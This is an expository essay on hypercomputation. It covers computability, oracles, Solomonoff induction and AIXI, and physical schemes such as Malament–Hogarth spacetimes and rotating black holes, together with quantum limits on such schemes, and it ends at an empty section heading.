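# How idealized reasoning agents fare if physics permits hypercomputation

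## Computability, oracles and universal induction

Hypercomputation means computing what no Turing machine, and therefore no ordinary computer program, can compute. The standard example is a device that reports correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Nobody has built one, and it is unsettled whether the laws of physics allow one. The arguments draw on rotating black holes, analog circuits and the statistics of quantum measurements.

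Two well-known mathematical models of ideal reasoning assume that the world is computable. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts data by weighing every computable way of producing them. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter based on Solomonoff induction, uses the same weighing to choose actions. Both have strong guarantees, but only if the world is one of the computable possibilities. If physics permits hypercomputation, that condition may fail. It is then unclear what such a reasoner would predict, how well it would do, and whether any reasoner could have good grounds for believing that an apparent hypercomputer is genuine.

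### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine meant to be able to calculate anything a person can by following fixed rules. In the version given in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), the machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank; a head that scans one cell at a time; and a control that is always in one of finitely many states. Its program is a finite list of rules, each of which specifies, for a given state and scanned symbol, an action (write a symbol, or move the head one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine halts if no rule covers its current state and scanned symbol, and its output is the string left on the tape. If that never happens, it runs for ever.

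Each Turing machine is defined by a finite list of rules, so one can number all Turing machines as $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. A single universal machine can simulate any other, given that machine's number and an input. Python and Conway's Game of Life compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable in questions of computability. A question is Turing-computable, or simply computable, if some program always finishes with the right answer. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, but far more ways to assign yes or no to every whole number, so nearly all such assignments are uncomputable. Most of these are of no interest, but an exception is the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops on a given input.

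No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could. We could then build a program D that takes a number $i$ and uses H to check whether program $T_i$ halts on input $i$. If H reports that it halts, D loops forever. If H reports that it never halts, D stops. D is also a program, so it has a number, $d$. If D halts on input $d$, H reports that it halts, so D loops. If D loops on input $d$, H reports that it never halts, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H does not exist. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many such attributions and questions them.

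Running a program until it halts confirms that it halts, but no amount of running confirms that a program never will, and proof helps only sometimes. Suppose a formal theory proves only truths and a machine can check its proofs. If the theory could prove "this program never halts" whenever that was true, one could run any program while searching for such a proof, and one of the two searches would always succeed. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So for every such theory, there are programs that run forever but that the theory cannot prove do so. Someone given a box that claims to answer halting questions can therefore eventually confirm each correct "halts" by running the program, but some correct "never halts" answers cannot be proved in whatever system of proof the person has settled on.

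The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can run on an initially blank tape before halting. Someone who knew BB(n), or any larger number, could determine whether any such machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. A computable function that exceeded BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for machines started on a blank tape, which is as hard as the general halting problem. No such function exists, and in fact BB(n) eventually outgrows every computable function.

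### Oracles and degrees of uncomputability

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) introduced the oracle, a hypothetical black box that answers, in one step, any question from some fixed class that may be uncomputable. Turing did not say how an oracle works, except that it could not itself be a machine. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can consult an oracle as many times as needed. With a halting oracle, it could settle many questions of ordinary mathematics. For example, it could determine whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes by checking with the oracle whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops.

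A halting oracle still does not make everything computable. The proof above also works if "program" is replaced by "program that may consult a halting oracle", so no machine with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for all such machines. A stronger oracle can solve that problem, but machines that use it have a halting problem they cannot solve, and so on through endless degrees of uncomputability.

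Logicians rank these degrees in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how many alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers they need in front of a condition that a program can check. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the hierarchy to measure how far ideal agents are from being computable. The lowest levels of the hierarchy are as follows, where S stands for any computable test.

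| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | Is there a k such that S(k)? | Does program p halt? |
| Π₁ | Does S(k) hold for every k? | Does program p run for ever? |
| Σ₂ | Is there a k such that S(k, l) holds for every l? | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | For every k, is there an l such that S(k, l)? | Does p halt on every input? |

A machine with a halting oracle can answer every question in the top two rows. For a Σ₂ question, it will eventually confirm a "yes" but may search for ever when the answer is "no". More generally, by Post's theorem, each level consists of what a machine can enumerate with an oracle for the level below.

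Between the computable and the hopeless lie quantities that an ordinary program can approach. A number is lower semicomputable if some program produces a rising series of estimates that converges to it, without ever announcing how close the current estimate is. Chaitin's Omega, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduced, is an example. It is the probability that a universal machine halts when fair coin flips supply its program. The machine has to be one whose programs are self-delimiting, meaning that each program marks its own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of $|p|$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and

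$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-|p|}.$$

One can approximate Omega from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a total whenever a program p halts. The total never falls and never exceeds Omega, but one can never tell how much is still to come, since that would solve the halting problem. Given the first n binary digits of Omega, one can continue until the total reaches the number those digits represent. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running then will never halt, because halting would push the total above Omega. The digits encode these answers so compactly that any program that prints the first n of them must be at least about n bits long.

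A weaker kind of approximation lets the estimates move both up and down. An answer is limit computable if a program can revise it finitely many times and then leave it permanently at the right value. (For real numbers, the estimates need only converge.) The halting problem is limit computable because a procedure can start with the answer "never halts", run the program, and change the answer to "halts" if the program stops. This takes at most one revision and always ends with the correct answer, but there is no general way to tell whether the revision is still to come. E Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam studied such trial-and-error procedures in the 1960s. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for a theoretical ideal, because no ordinary program can converge to an answer that lacks it.

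### What a person can calculate and what nature can do

The Church–Turing thesis was originally about human calculation and does not rule out hypercomputers, though people often cite it as if it did. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir 2019) formulates it as the claim that every function an idealized human computer can compute is Turing-computable. A "computer" in 1936 was a clerk who worked through sums by rote, and Turing's best-known argument for the thesis starts from the clerk's limits. The clerk can take in only a bounded number of symbols at a glance, shift attention only a bounded distance at a time, and alter one symbol per simple operation. The clerk also has finitely many "states of mind", and the current state and the symbols in view together determine the next step. A Turing machine can simulate any clerk within those limits. Two further facts support the thesis: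 every rival definition of calculation from the 1930s picked out the same functions, and decades of attempts have produced no counterexample.

The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is strong, but it concerns what a clerk can compute by following rules by hand. The logician Robin Gandy pointed out that Turing's limits do not carry over to a machine that prints any number of symbols at once, and there is no reason why a black hole or a turbulent fluid should be subject to them. The thesis could therefore be true even in a universe that contains hypercomputers. Bédard makes the point with the Zeno machine, which performs its first step in half a second, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so completes infinitely many steps within one second. On paper it computes more than any Turing machine, and the reason for rejecting it is the physical one that nobody can build it.

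Claims about what can be computed in nature therefore need separate theses. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of the physical Church–Turing thesis.

- The modest thesis concerns only systems that compute: "Every function computed by any physical computing system is Turing computable." A working hypercomputer would refute it.
- The bold thesis covers planets and weather as well as computers. A universal Turing machine, it holds, can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. It descends from proposals that Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch published independently in 1985.
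- The super-bold thesis adds questions about the unlimited future, such as whether the solar system is stable or whether a motion ever repeats itself. All of these, too, would have to be computable.

The super-bold thesis entails the bold thesis, which entails the modest one. A hypercomputer would refute all three, but the super-bold thesis could be false without one. A universe containing only a Turing machine with an endless tape would refute it, since no program could decide whether that machine ever halts. Yet that universe would contain no hypercomputer, and a second Turing machine could simulate it step by step. A proof that some question about a physical system is undecidable may likewise refute the super-bold thesis without providing any way to answer the question.

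Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, show that the same system can often be said to perform infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer translates its states into symbols. If any translation were allowed, a kitchen clock would count as computing the halting problem under a code that reads its nth tick as "halts" or "never halts" according to the truth about the nth program. Gualtiero Piccinini proposes in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (2011) that a process should count only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of the function. This excludes the clock, because nobody could apply the code without already knowing the answers. It also excludes a device that merely settles on the right answer in the limit. A hypercomputer, then, is a physical system whose outputs someone can use to answer questions that no Turing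 machine can answer. Piccinini judged that none of the counterexamples to the thesis proposed by 2011 had been shown to meet his condition.

What a physical theory allows can also differ from what nature allows. *Hypercomputation* describes the logician Georg Kreisel's thesis that current physics allows discrete systems to behave only in computable ways, and objects that this is a claim about current theory rather than about the universe. Likewise, if a theory's equations allow a hypercomputer, nature allows one only if the theory still holds under the extreme conditions the device requires.

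Gandy showed that a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis follows if space and time are homogeneous and if both the density of information and the speed at which it travels are bounded. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) prove a quantum counterpart in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, and note that quantum theory without such extra postulates could violate the thesis. These results help structure the search for hypercomputers, because any hypercomputer within their scope must violate at least one premise. Whether the premises are true is a matter for experiment. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of their three theses holds.

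### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Prediction from data requires some judgement about which patterns to expect. Solomonoff's idea was to prefer patterns that a short program can generate. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where U is a universal machine with self-delimiting programs. A million zeros have low complexity. A typical record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, since no description of it is much shorter than the record itself. The choice of U matters only up to a constant: if one machine has a short program for x, any other has one that is longer by at most the length of a translator between the two. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns against making too much of this. The constant is harmless for very long strings, but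 for any particular string the choice of machine can change the complexity by any amount.

The universal prior M puts the preference for short programs into the form of a probability. Let U now be a universal machine that reads a stream of input bits and prints a stream of output bits, without ever taking back what it has printed. Then M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x when the input consists of fair coin flips:

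$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

To avoid double counting, the sum includes only minimal programs, which contain no bits beyond those U needs to print x. A program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

M can also be defined as a weighted average over hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a way a program could turn coin flips into data, and each has a positive weight. Because the programs use coin flips, M can include random processes, even though any endless sequence that a truly random process produces is uncomputable. For example, M includes the hypothesis that the data are independent fair flips, which is a computable probability distribution. M leaves out processes whose probabilities no program can compute or approach from below.

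M falls short of being an ordinary probability distribution. After any string x, the next bit should be a 0 or a 1, and the two probabilities should add up to that of x. But some programs print x and then run on for ever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards M(x) and towards neither continuation, so

$$M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).$$

Mathematicians call a function that loses probability in this way a semimeasure. One could try to exclude the programs that stop producing output, but recognizing them in general would require solving a version of the halting problem.

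M is also uncomputable, for the same reason as Omega. It is lower semicomputable, because one can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those whose output so far begins with x. Suppose one could also compute M(1), the probability that the first bit is a 1, to any desired accuracy. For any program q, one can write an n-bit program p that runs q and prints a 1 if q halts. One then adds up weights for M(1) until the total is less than $2^{-n}$ below the true value. If p has printed nothing by then, it never will, because its own weight would take the total past M(1), so q never halts. A method for computing M would therefore solve the halting problem. Predictions are slightly harder to compute than M itself, because they are ratios of two numbers that can each be approximated only from below. Estimates of them can therefore both rise and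 fall, and Leike and Hutter classify them as limit-computable. Putnam showed in 1963 that any predictor able to learn every computable pattern must be uncomputable.

In return, M learns any computable pattern, and quickly. Suppose the data are the output of a 100-bit program. That program alone contributes $2^{-100}$ to the sum, so M never assigns the data seen so far a probability below $2^{-100}$, however long they grow. A common way to score a predictor is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. M's total log loss on this sequence can therefore never exceed 100 bits. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. At nearly every other step, M must give the true next bit a probability close to one.

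The general theorem covers data with a random element. Let μ be the true distribution of the data, and suppose that μ is computable. Solomonoff proved in 1978, in the form that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives it, that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\big(M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + c .$$

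Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before time t, $\mathbf{E}_{\mu}$ is the average over the data that μ might produce, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and c is a constant. The left-hand side adds up the squared gaps between M's predictions and the correct probabilities over the whole infinite future. Because the right-hand side is finite, the gaps must shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The bound on the total error is smaller for simpler worlds. For a biased coin, M's predictions converge to the coin's bias, not to the outcomes of individual tosses. The proof needs the assumption about μ because, for an uncomputable μ that no program approximates, K(μ) has no finite value and the bound places no limit on the error.

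### AIXI

A predictor only watches. An agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. Hutter models this as an exchange in cycles: in cycle t the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. AIXI is the agent that picks its action by the rule

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

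The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the environment, taking actions as input and returning percepts. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight that M would give it. The condition $q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}$ keeps only the programs that, given the actions from cycles 1 to m, return exactly the percepts from those cycles. The past part of that history has already happened, so a program that gets even one past percept wrong is permanently excluded. The future part is a possible continuation. The horizon m is the last cycle the agent cares about, and $r_t+\cdots+r_m$ is the reward it would collect from now until then. The sums over e average over what the environment may do, and each max represents the agent choosing its best action when the time comes. The "arg max" at the front returns the action that makes the whole expression largest.

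An improbable hypothesis can determine what AIXI does if enough reward depends on it. Suppose the agent is in its last cycle and must press one of two buttons. Two programs are consistent with its history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so the shorter has four times the weight of the longer. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the longer program, the left button gives 0 and the right gives 5. The weighted reward is 4 × 1 = 4 for the left button and 1 × 5 = 5 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button even though it considers the longer program much less likely.

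Definitions differ in detail. Leike and Hutter, for example, replace the fixed horizon with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. They also show that AIXI in its usual form is not even limit computable. As with M, nobody proposes to run AIXI. It is meant as a standard for what an agent would do if it had no computational limits and its only problem were ignorance of the world.

### A world that is not on the list

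A Bayesian agent, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them on evidence, can normally count on learning only if its prior gives positive probability to the world it is in. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Leike and Hutter consider it a weak assumption for AIXI because its prior covers such a large class of environments. This class includes every computable probability distribution, and so every world in which the bold physical thesis holds in a form that allows for chance.

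Sterkenburg is less willing to grant the restriction to computable hypotheses, which he treats as an assumption about the world like any other. Calling the resulting predictor universal commits one to something like a physical Church–Turing thesis, which is hard to evaluate. The statistician Mark Schervish had remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as anyone knows, is not subject to the computational limits of statisticians. The construction is also odd because M and AIXI are themselves uncomputable but include only computable worlds among their hypotheses.

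If AIXI interacts with a box that correctly answers halting questions, no hypothesis in its prior describes the box correctly for all questions. Yet after any finite number of questions, some program agrees with every answer so far, even if it only stores those answers in a list. Each such computable mimic of the box eventually goes wrong, but another always fits the evidence, and AIXI has no other kind of hypothesis to turn to. The convergence theorem does not apply here, because its premise is false. This raises the questions of what M would predict for the next answer, what AIXI would bet on it, and whether a reasoner with a wider prior could ever rightly conclude that the box is more than a mimic.

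## General relativity: spacetimes that give a computer infinite time

An ordinary computer could answer any halting question if it had time to complete infinitely many steps. The simplest way to imagine this is a Zeno machine, whose nth step takes 1/2ⁿ seconds, so that infinitely many steps fit into one second. The mathematician Hermann Weyl discussed such machines in 1927.

Suppose the machine has a lamp that is initially off. It runs some program p and switches the lamp on if p halts. After one second, the lamp is on if and only if p ever halts. The machine would therefore be a halting oracle, able to answer every Σ₁ and Π₁ question. Deciding whether p halts on every input is harder, since that would take an infinite series of such runs.

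Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, doubts that the final state of Thomson's lamp would tell us anything. The philosopher James Thomson imagined someone switching a lamp on and off infinitely many times, at ever shorter intervals, within two minutes. This description fixes the lamp's state at every moment before the end but, as Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1962, not at the end itself. Müller argues that an accelerating machine's steps likewise don't determine its output, and that any rule strong enough to make them do so leads to contradictions.

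The halting lamp seems easier than Thomson's. It changes at most once, so we only have to assume that it stays as it is when nobody touches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) also describes a version of Thomson's lamp, devised by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, that has a definite final state. A ball bounces lower and lower on a metal plate, closing the lamp's circuit whenever it touches. Once the ball comes to rest, the lamp is on.

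The physical objection to accelerating machines is harder to answer. Their parts must either speed up without limit or shrink towards nothing, and Hogarth (1994), in *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability*, presumes that the laws of physics, whatever they turn out to be, forbid both.

### Infinite time at ordinary speed

General relativity suggests a way to give a computer more time without speeding it up. Two clocks that part and meet again can show different elapsed times, because the time each one records (its proper time) depends on its path through spacetime. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky proposed in 1990 that a computer could therefore work for a very long time while its user waits only briefly.

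In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, the computer's time is infinite and the user's is finite. Such a spacetime contains a path γ and an event q for which

$$\|\gamma\| = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma \subset J^-(q).$$

Here ‖γ‖ is the time a clock travelling along γ would record, and J⁻(q) is the causal past of q, the set of all events from which a signal no faster than light can reach q. A computer on γ can work forever, and every message it sends can reach q. An observer who starts beside the computer can get to q in a finite time by their own watch.

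The computer never finishes, and at every moment it has completed only finitely many steps. The observer needs to know only whether a message arrived before q. This setup largely avoids Müller's difficulty about the state of a machine after its last step.

Such spacetimes are easy to describe mathematically. One example, which Hogarth takes from Earman and Norton, is flat spacetime with a single point removed and distances and durations stretched without limit around the gap. A clock heading for the missing point ticks for ever. The stretching leaves the paths of light unchanged, so an event just beyond the gap still has the clock's whole history in its past. Andréka, Németi and Székely (2011) note in *Closed Timelike Curves in Relativistic Computation* that any spacetime with a closed timelike curve (a path that leads back into its own past) also meets the definition. Less contrived examples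 are anti-de Sitter spacetime, an empty universe with a negative cosmological constant, and the standard solutions for black holes that rotate or carry electric charge.

### The rotating black hole

Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, worked out a detailed scheme for a Kerr black hole, which rotates and has no charge. Two lengths describe the hole: m, which is proportional to its mass, and a, which measures its rotation. If a is greater than zero and less than m, the hole has two horizons, at radii

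$$r_\pm = m \pm \sqrt{m^2 - a^2}.$$

For a = 0.8m, the outer and inner horizons lie at 1.6m and 0.4m. Nothing that crosses the outer horizon can come back out. Complete information about the world outside the black hole does not determine what happens beyond the inner horizon.

The observer and the computer start together outside the hole, with a program p and an agreed code. The computer stays outside on a stable circular orbit and runs p. If p halts, the computer sends the observer one coded flash of light, and otherwise it sends nothing. The observer takes a copy of p and falls in. Both move in free fall, so neither feels any acceleration. The observer crosses the outer horizon and reaches the inner one after a finite time by their own clock. An observer with energy E needs an angular momentum L in the range

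$$\frac{2mEr_-}{a} < L < \frac{2mEr_+}{a}$$

to cross the inner horizon at a point that has the computer's entire future in its causal past.

Light that leaves the computer after a million years, or after 10¹⁰⁰ years, still reaches this observer before the crossing. The later a flash is sent, the closer to the crossing it arrives. If the observer reaches the inner horizon without seeing a flash, the computer never sent one, so p never halts. Etesi and Németi's example is the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The computer derives one theorem after another and sends a flash only if it finds a contradiction.

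The observer can check a flash by using its arrival time to work out when the computer must have sent it, and so roughly how many steps p had run. If p does not halt when the observer runs it for about that many steps, the flash was false. The observer cannot check silence this way, and silence means "never halts" only if the computer kept working forever and the observer would have detected any flash it sent.

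A non-rotating, uncharged black hole does not work, because it has no inner horizon and everything that falls in hits the singularity at its centre. From the computer's point of view, the falling observer slows down and hovers at the horizon for ever, but light that leaves the computer too late never catches up before the observer reaches the singularity. The observer therefore sees only a finite part of the computation and, if no message arrives, learns only that p did not halt during that part. In a Kerr hole the singularity is a ring, and the observer can avoid it.

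### How far up the hierarchy

An observer using one such black hole can answer every halting question, and so can decide every Σ₁ and Π₁ question. Etesi and Németi prove that the observer can also do slightly more. Suppose the computer can send two distinguishable flashes, one if program A halts and the other if program B halts. The observer can then determine whether A halts and B runs forever, which in general is neither a Σ₁ nor a Π₁ question. This is a Σ₂ question, but an easy one, because two queries to a halting oracle would settle it. Their propositions cover infinitely many Σ₂ sets of this sort, but not every Σ₂ question.

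Hogarth reaches the higher levels with more elaborate spacetimes, which he calls SAD, for "arithmetical sentence deciding". A SAD₁ spacetime is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. A SAD₂ spacetime contains an infinite sequence of separate SAD₁ regions, each in the past of the next and all in the past of one event q. Suppose the question is whether p halts on every input, which is Π₂. Region 1 is used to determine whether p halts on input 1, region 2 whether it halts on input 2, and so on. The first region where p is found to run for ever sends a signal to q, and another to the later regions that stops them from signalling q. So p halts on every input exactly when no signal reaches q.

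A string of SAD₂ regions makes a SAD₃ spacetime, which can decide statements with three alternating quantifiers, and each further level adds one more quantifier. A spacetime that contains regions of every level can decide every sentence of arithmetic. Hogarth's explicit example is flat spacetime with a line segment removed and its surroundings stretched, which is unlikely to describe the real universe. He thought anti-de Sitter spacetime would probably work as well, but had no proof. Some functions would still be out of reach. Etesi and Németi point out that the schemes a finite text can describe, like programs, are too few to cover every function.

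### Objections and replies

Earman and Norton (1993), in *Forever is a Day*, asked whether an observer in such a spacetime could learn the outcome of an infinite computation. One of their main worries is blueshift. The observer receives signals from the computer's entire infinite future within a finite time, so the signals arrive at ever higher frequencies. If the computer shines a steady beam, the observer receives infinite energy before the crossing.

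Etesi and Németi reply that their computer sends at most one short flash, whose energy stays finite even after amplification. That deals with the computer's own light, but other radiation falls into the hole too. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in anti-de Sitter spacetime, even slight thermal noise would eventually drown out the messages. The compression also shortens the flash, so the observer must be able to detect arbitrarily brief ones. Classical physics allows this, but Etesi and Németi concede that quantum physics may not, if the Planck time of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds is the shortest meaningful interval. The observer would then miss a sufficiently late flash, so seeing no flash would not show that the computer never sent one.

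The same amplification makes small disturbances that fall into the hole grow without limit at the inner horizon, an effect called mass inflation, which turns the horizon into a singularity. In response, Etesi and Németi cite calculations by the physicist Amos Ori, which suggest that the singularity is weak. The curvature diverges, but a body that crosses stretches by only a finite amount. For a hole of ten million solar masses whose disturbance is a million years old, the body's length changes by at most about one part in 10⁵⁵. Further work by Ori and Lior Burko found that the effects of the radiation are also finite, although the pairs of particles it creates might still be dangerous. These calculations are classical and deal more fully with charged holes than with rotating ones.

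The scheme can outdo an ordinary computer only if the observer survives crossing the inner horizon. If p halts, a flash arrives before the crossing, so even a doomed observer could learn this, but an ordinary computer would eventually find it out too. The absence of a flash shows that p never halts only once the observer reaches the crossing, and nobody can use that answer if the inner horizon kills the observer. The scheme would then fail Piccinini's condition that a finite observer must be able to obtain the answers. An observer who survives has the answer but cannot take it home, because there is no way back through the outer horizon.

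A more general objection is Roger Penrose's cosmic censorship conjecture, which holds that all physically reasonable spacetimes are globally hyperbolic. In a globally hyperbolic spacetime, some snapshot of the whole universe determines everything else that happens in it. No Malament–Hogarth spacetime has this property, so if Penrose is right, none of these schemes can work in nature.

The conjecture remains unproved, and Manchak, in *Malament-Hogarth Machines*, considers its status far from settled. Etesi, in *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture based on computability*, notes that a standard formulation makes exceptions for spacetimes such as Kerr's, which physicists still want to count as relevant. He proposes restating the conjecture to say that a reasonable spacetime is either globally hyperbolic or Malament–Hogarth. Stannett (2008), in *The Computational Status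 of Physics*, writes that censorship is no longer an issue for slowly rotating holes. That seems too quick, because the full Kerr solution is not globally hyperbolic even for slow rotation, and exempting it from the conjecture is no evidence that real black holes have such interiors.

Black holes also lose energy as Hawking radiation. Etesi and Németi accept that this may make every black hole evaporate completely in a finite time, leaving the computer with nothing to orbit and no observer to signal to.

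Even if the black hole lasted forever, the computer would also have to keep working forever. Etesi and Németi cite calculations indicating that gravitational radiation barely disturbs the computer's orbit, so keeping it in place should take little effort. Memory is a bigger problem. A computer with a fixed number of possible states must eventually repeat one and then loop. An ordinary computer can detect the repetition, so infinite time on a machine with fixed memory decides nothing uncomputable. The machine therefore needs unlimited memory as well, and Andréka and colleagues acknowledge that the usual argument for Malament–Hogarth computers leaves this requirement out.

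### A quantum limit on speed-up

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, take up the quantum effects that Etesi and Németi left out. They define the time advantage α as the computer's running time divided by the time the observer experiences,

$$\alpha = \frac{\tau_{\text{comp}}}{\tau_{\text{obs}}},$$

so a Malament–Hogarth scheme promises an infinite α.

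In flat spacetime the best strategy resembles the twin paradox. The computer coasts, and the observer accelerates steadily between the same two meeting points and ages less. The harder the observer accelerates, the larger α becomes. But quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer will find empty space warm. This is the Unruh effect, and the temperature is proportional to the acceleration. An observer who cannot survive above a temperature T therefore has a maximum acceleration. In units where the speed of light, the reduced Planck constant ħ and Boltzmann's constant k all equal 1, Borsten and Kim's formula for the resulting advantage simplifies to

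$$\alpha = \frac{\sinh(\pi T\tau)}{\pi T\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\alpha \le \pi T\tau,$$

where τ is the observer's own time.

Take an observer who can survive 300 K, about room temperature, for one second. In ordinary units the bound is πkTτ/ħ. The quantity kT/ħ is about 3.9 × 10¹³ per second, so ln α can be at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. That allows a time advantage of up to

$$e^{1.2\times 10^{14}} \approx 10^{5.4\times 10^{13}},$$

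a number with some 54 trillion digits. The age of the universe in seconds has 18 digits. To come near the limit, the observer would have to accelerate at about 7 × 10²² metres per second squared, nearly 10²² times the acceleration of gravity on Earth, so other things would kill the observer long before the heat did.

The bound rules out an infinite speed-up in flat spacetime but permits a finite one larger than any practical use would require. Even that speed-up would not settle the halting problem for small machines. One Turing machine with six states halts after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on), far more than the computer could perform in the time available.

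Borsten and Kim find that other routes do no better over long periods. An observer who moves in a circle gains only a fixed factor, however long the trip lasts. In de Sitter space, which models a universe whose expansion accelerates, the advantage levels off. In a universe that closes on itself, the observer could travel around it at nearly the speed of light without accelerating, and so without Unruh radiation. But the closed shape gives the vacuum an energy (the Casimir effect), and a fast enough observer would meet a destructive flow of momentum.

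Anti-de Sitter spacetime seems to escape the limit, at least in classical theory, where α is infinite. The observer stays at a fixed distance from the centre and feels no heat. The computer accelerates outwards and reaches the edge of the space after an infinite time by its own clock but a finite time by the observer's. Light from the edge also returns to the observer in a finite time.

The computer's acceleration, however, surrounds it with radiation at a constant temperature T. At any moment it has a small chance, roughly e^(−E/T), of meeting a particle with an energy E high enough to destroy it. Over an infinite time this is practically certain to happen. The expected lifetime is about e^(E/T), which is enormous but finite. Borsten and Kim then obtain

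$$\frac{\ln\alpha}{\tau_{\text{obs}}} \lesssim 4E,$$

which has nearly the same form as the flat-space bound, with the energy the computer can withstand in place of the observer's maximum temperature. The estimate assumes a computer of fixed durability. One that kept making backup copies of itself might last longer, but it would need ever more matter.

For the Kerr hole, Borsten and Kim first ask how the hole could last for ever. A charge that the hole cannot shed might stop its evaporation and leave a large remnant. They reject this because of the swampland conjectures, a set of conditions that physicists suspect every consistent theory of quantum gravity must satisfy. The other way is to surround the hole with radiation at its own temperature, so that it absorbs as much energy as it emits. That radiation reaches the computer as well and eventually destroys it, after a time given roughly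 by

$$\ln\tau_{\text{comp}} \sim \frac{\Lambda_{\text{comp}}}{T_{\text{Kerr}}},$$

where Λ_comp is the energy the computer can withstand. The hole's temperature is not zero, so the running time is again finite, and silence at the inner horizon no longer means that p never halts.

An observer can still beat the rate allowed by the flat-space formula in a single fall. By diving faster, they can make the trip between the two horizons as short as they like, so ln α divided by the observer's time has no upper limit. Borsten and Kim therefore apply their bound to the long-run average over many falls. An observer who survived the inner horizon would emerge in another universe and could repeat the process with another black hole. To rule this out, Borsten and Kim use the no-transmission principle, which Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz proposed for black holes in anti-de Sitter space. Under this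 principle, no signal can pass between the two universes, which implies that anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up. Borsten and Kim support its use by citing numerical and mathematical results that typical disturbances leave spacetime near the inner horizon too rough for its curvature to be well defined in the usual way.

The computer's finite lifetime is enough to prevent hypercomputation in a single fall, and the no-transmission principle prevents repeated falls. The exception is a black hole that rotates, or is charged, as much as possible. Its temperature is zero, so heat need not destroy the computer. Its two horizons coincide, and the observer's only obstacle is the no-transmission principle, which is unproved.

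Borsten and Kim's results cover only observers and computers with physical bodies, not observers made of pure information. If a scanner could read out a person's mind and transmit it at the speed of light, no time would pass for that person on the way. Quantum teleportation might do the same for a mind that depends on quantum states. Either method would pause the observer while the computer works. This can make a finite wait feel instantaneous, but it does not give the computer infinite time, so the excluded observers have no obvious way to solve the halting problem.

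A more serious limitation is that Borsten and Kim analyze several important spacetimes but do not prove a theorem about all solutions of general relativity. Their flat-space bound uses well-established quantum field theory, whereas their treatment of black holes depends on conjectures about quantum gravity.

They also discuss memory. A computer of diameter D and energy E can have at most N distinguishable states, where

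$$\frac{\ln N}{D} \le \pi E .$$

The Bekenstein bound limits a computer one metre across with a mass of one kilogram to about 10⁴³ bits. That is far more than any existing machine has, but it is finite, so the computer would have to keep growing in size or energy to carry out an arbitrary endless computation.

### What a solution of the equations shows

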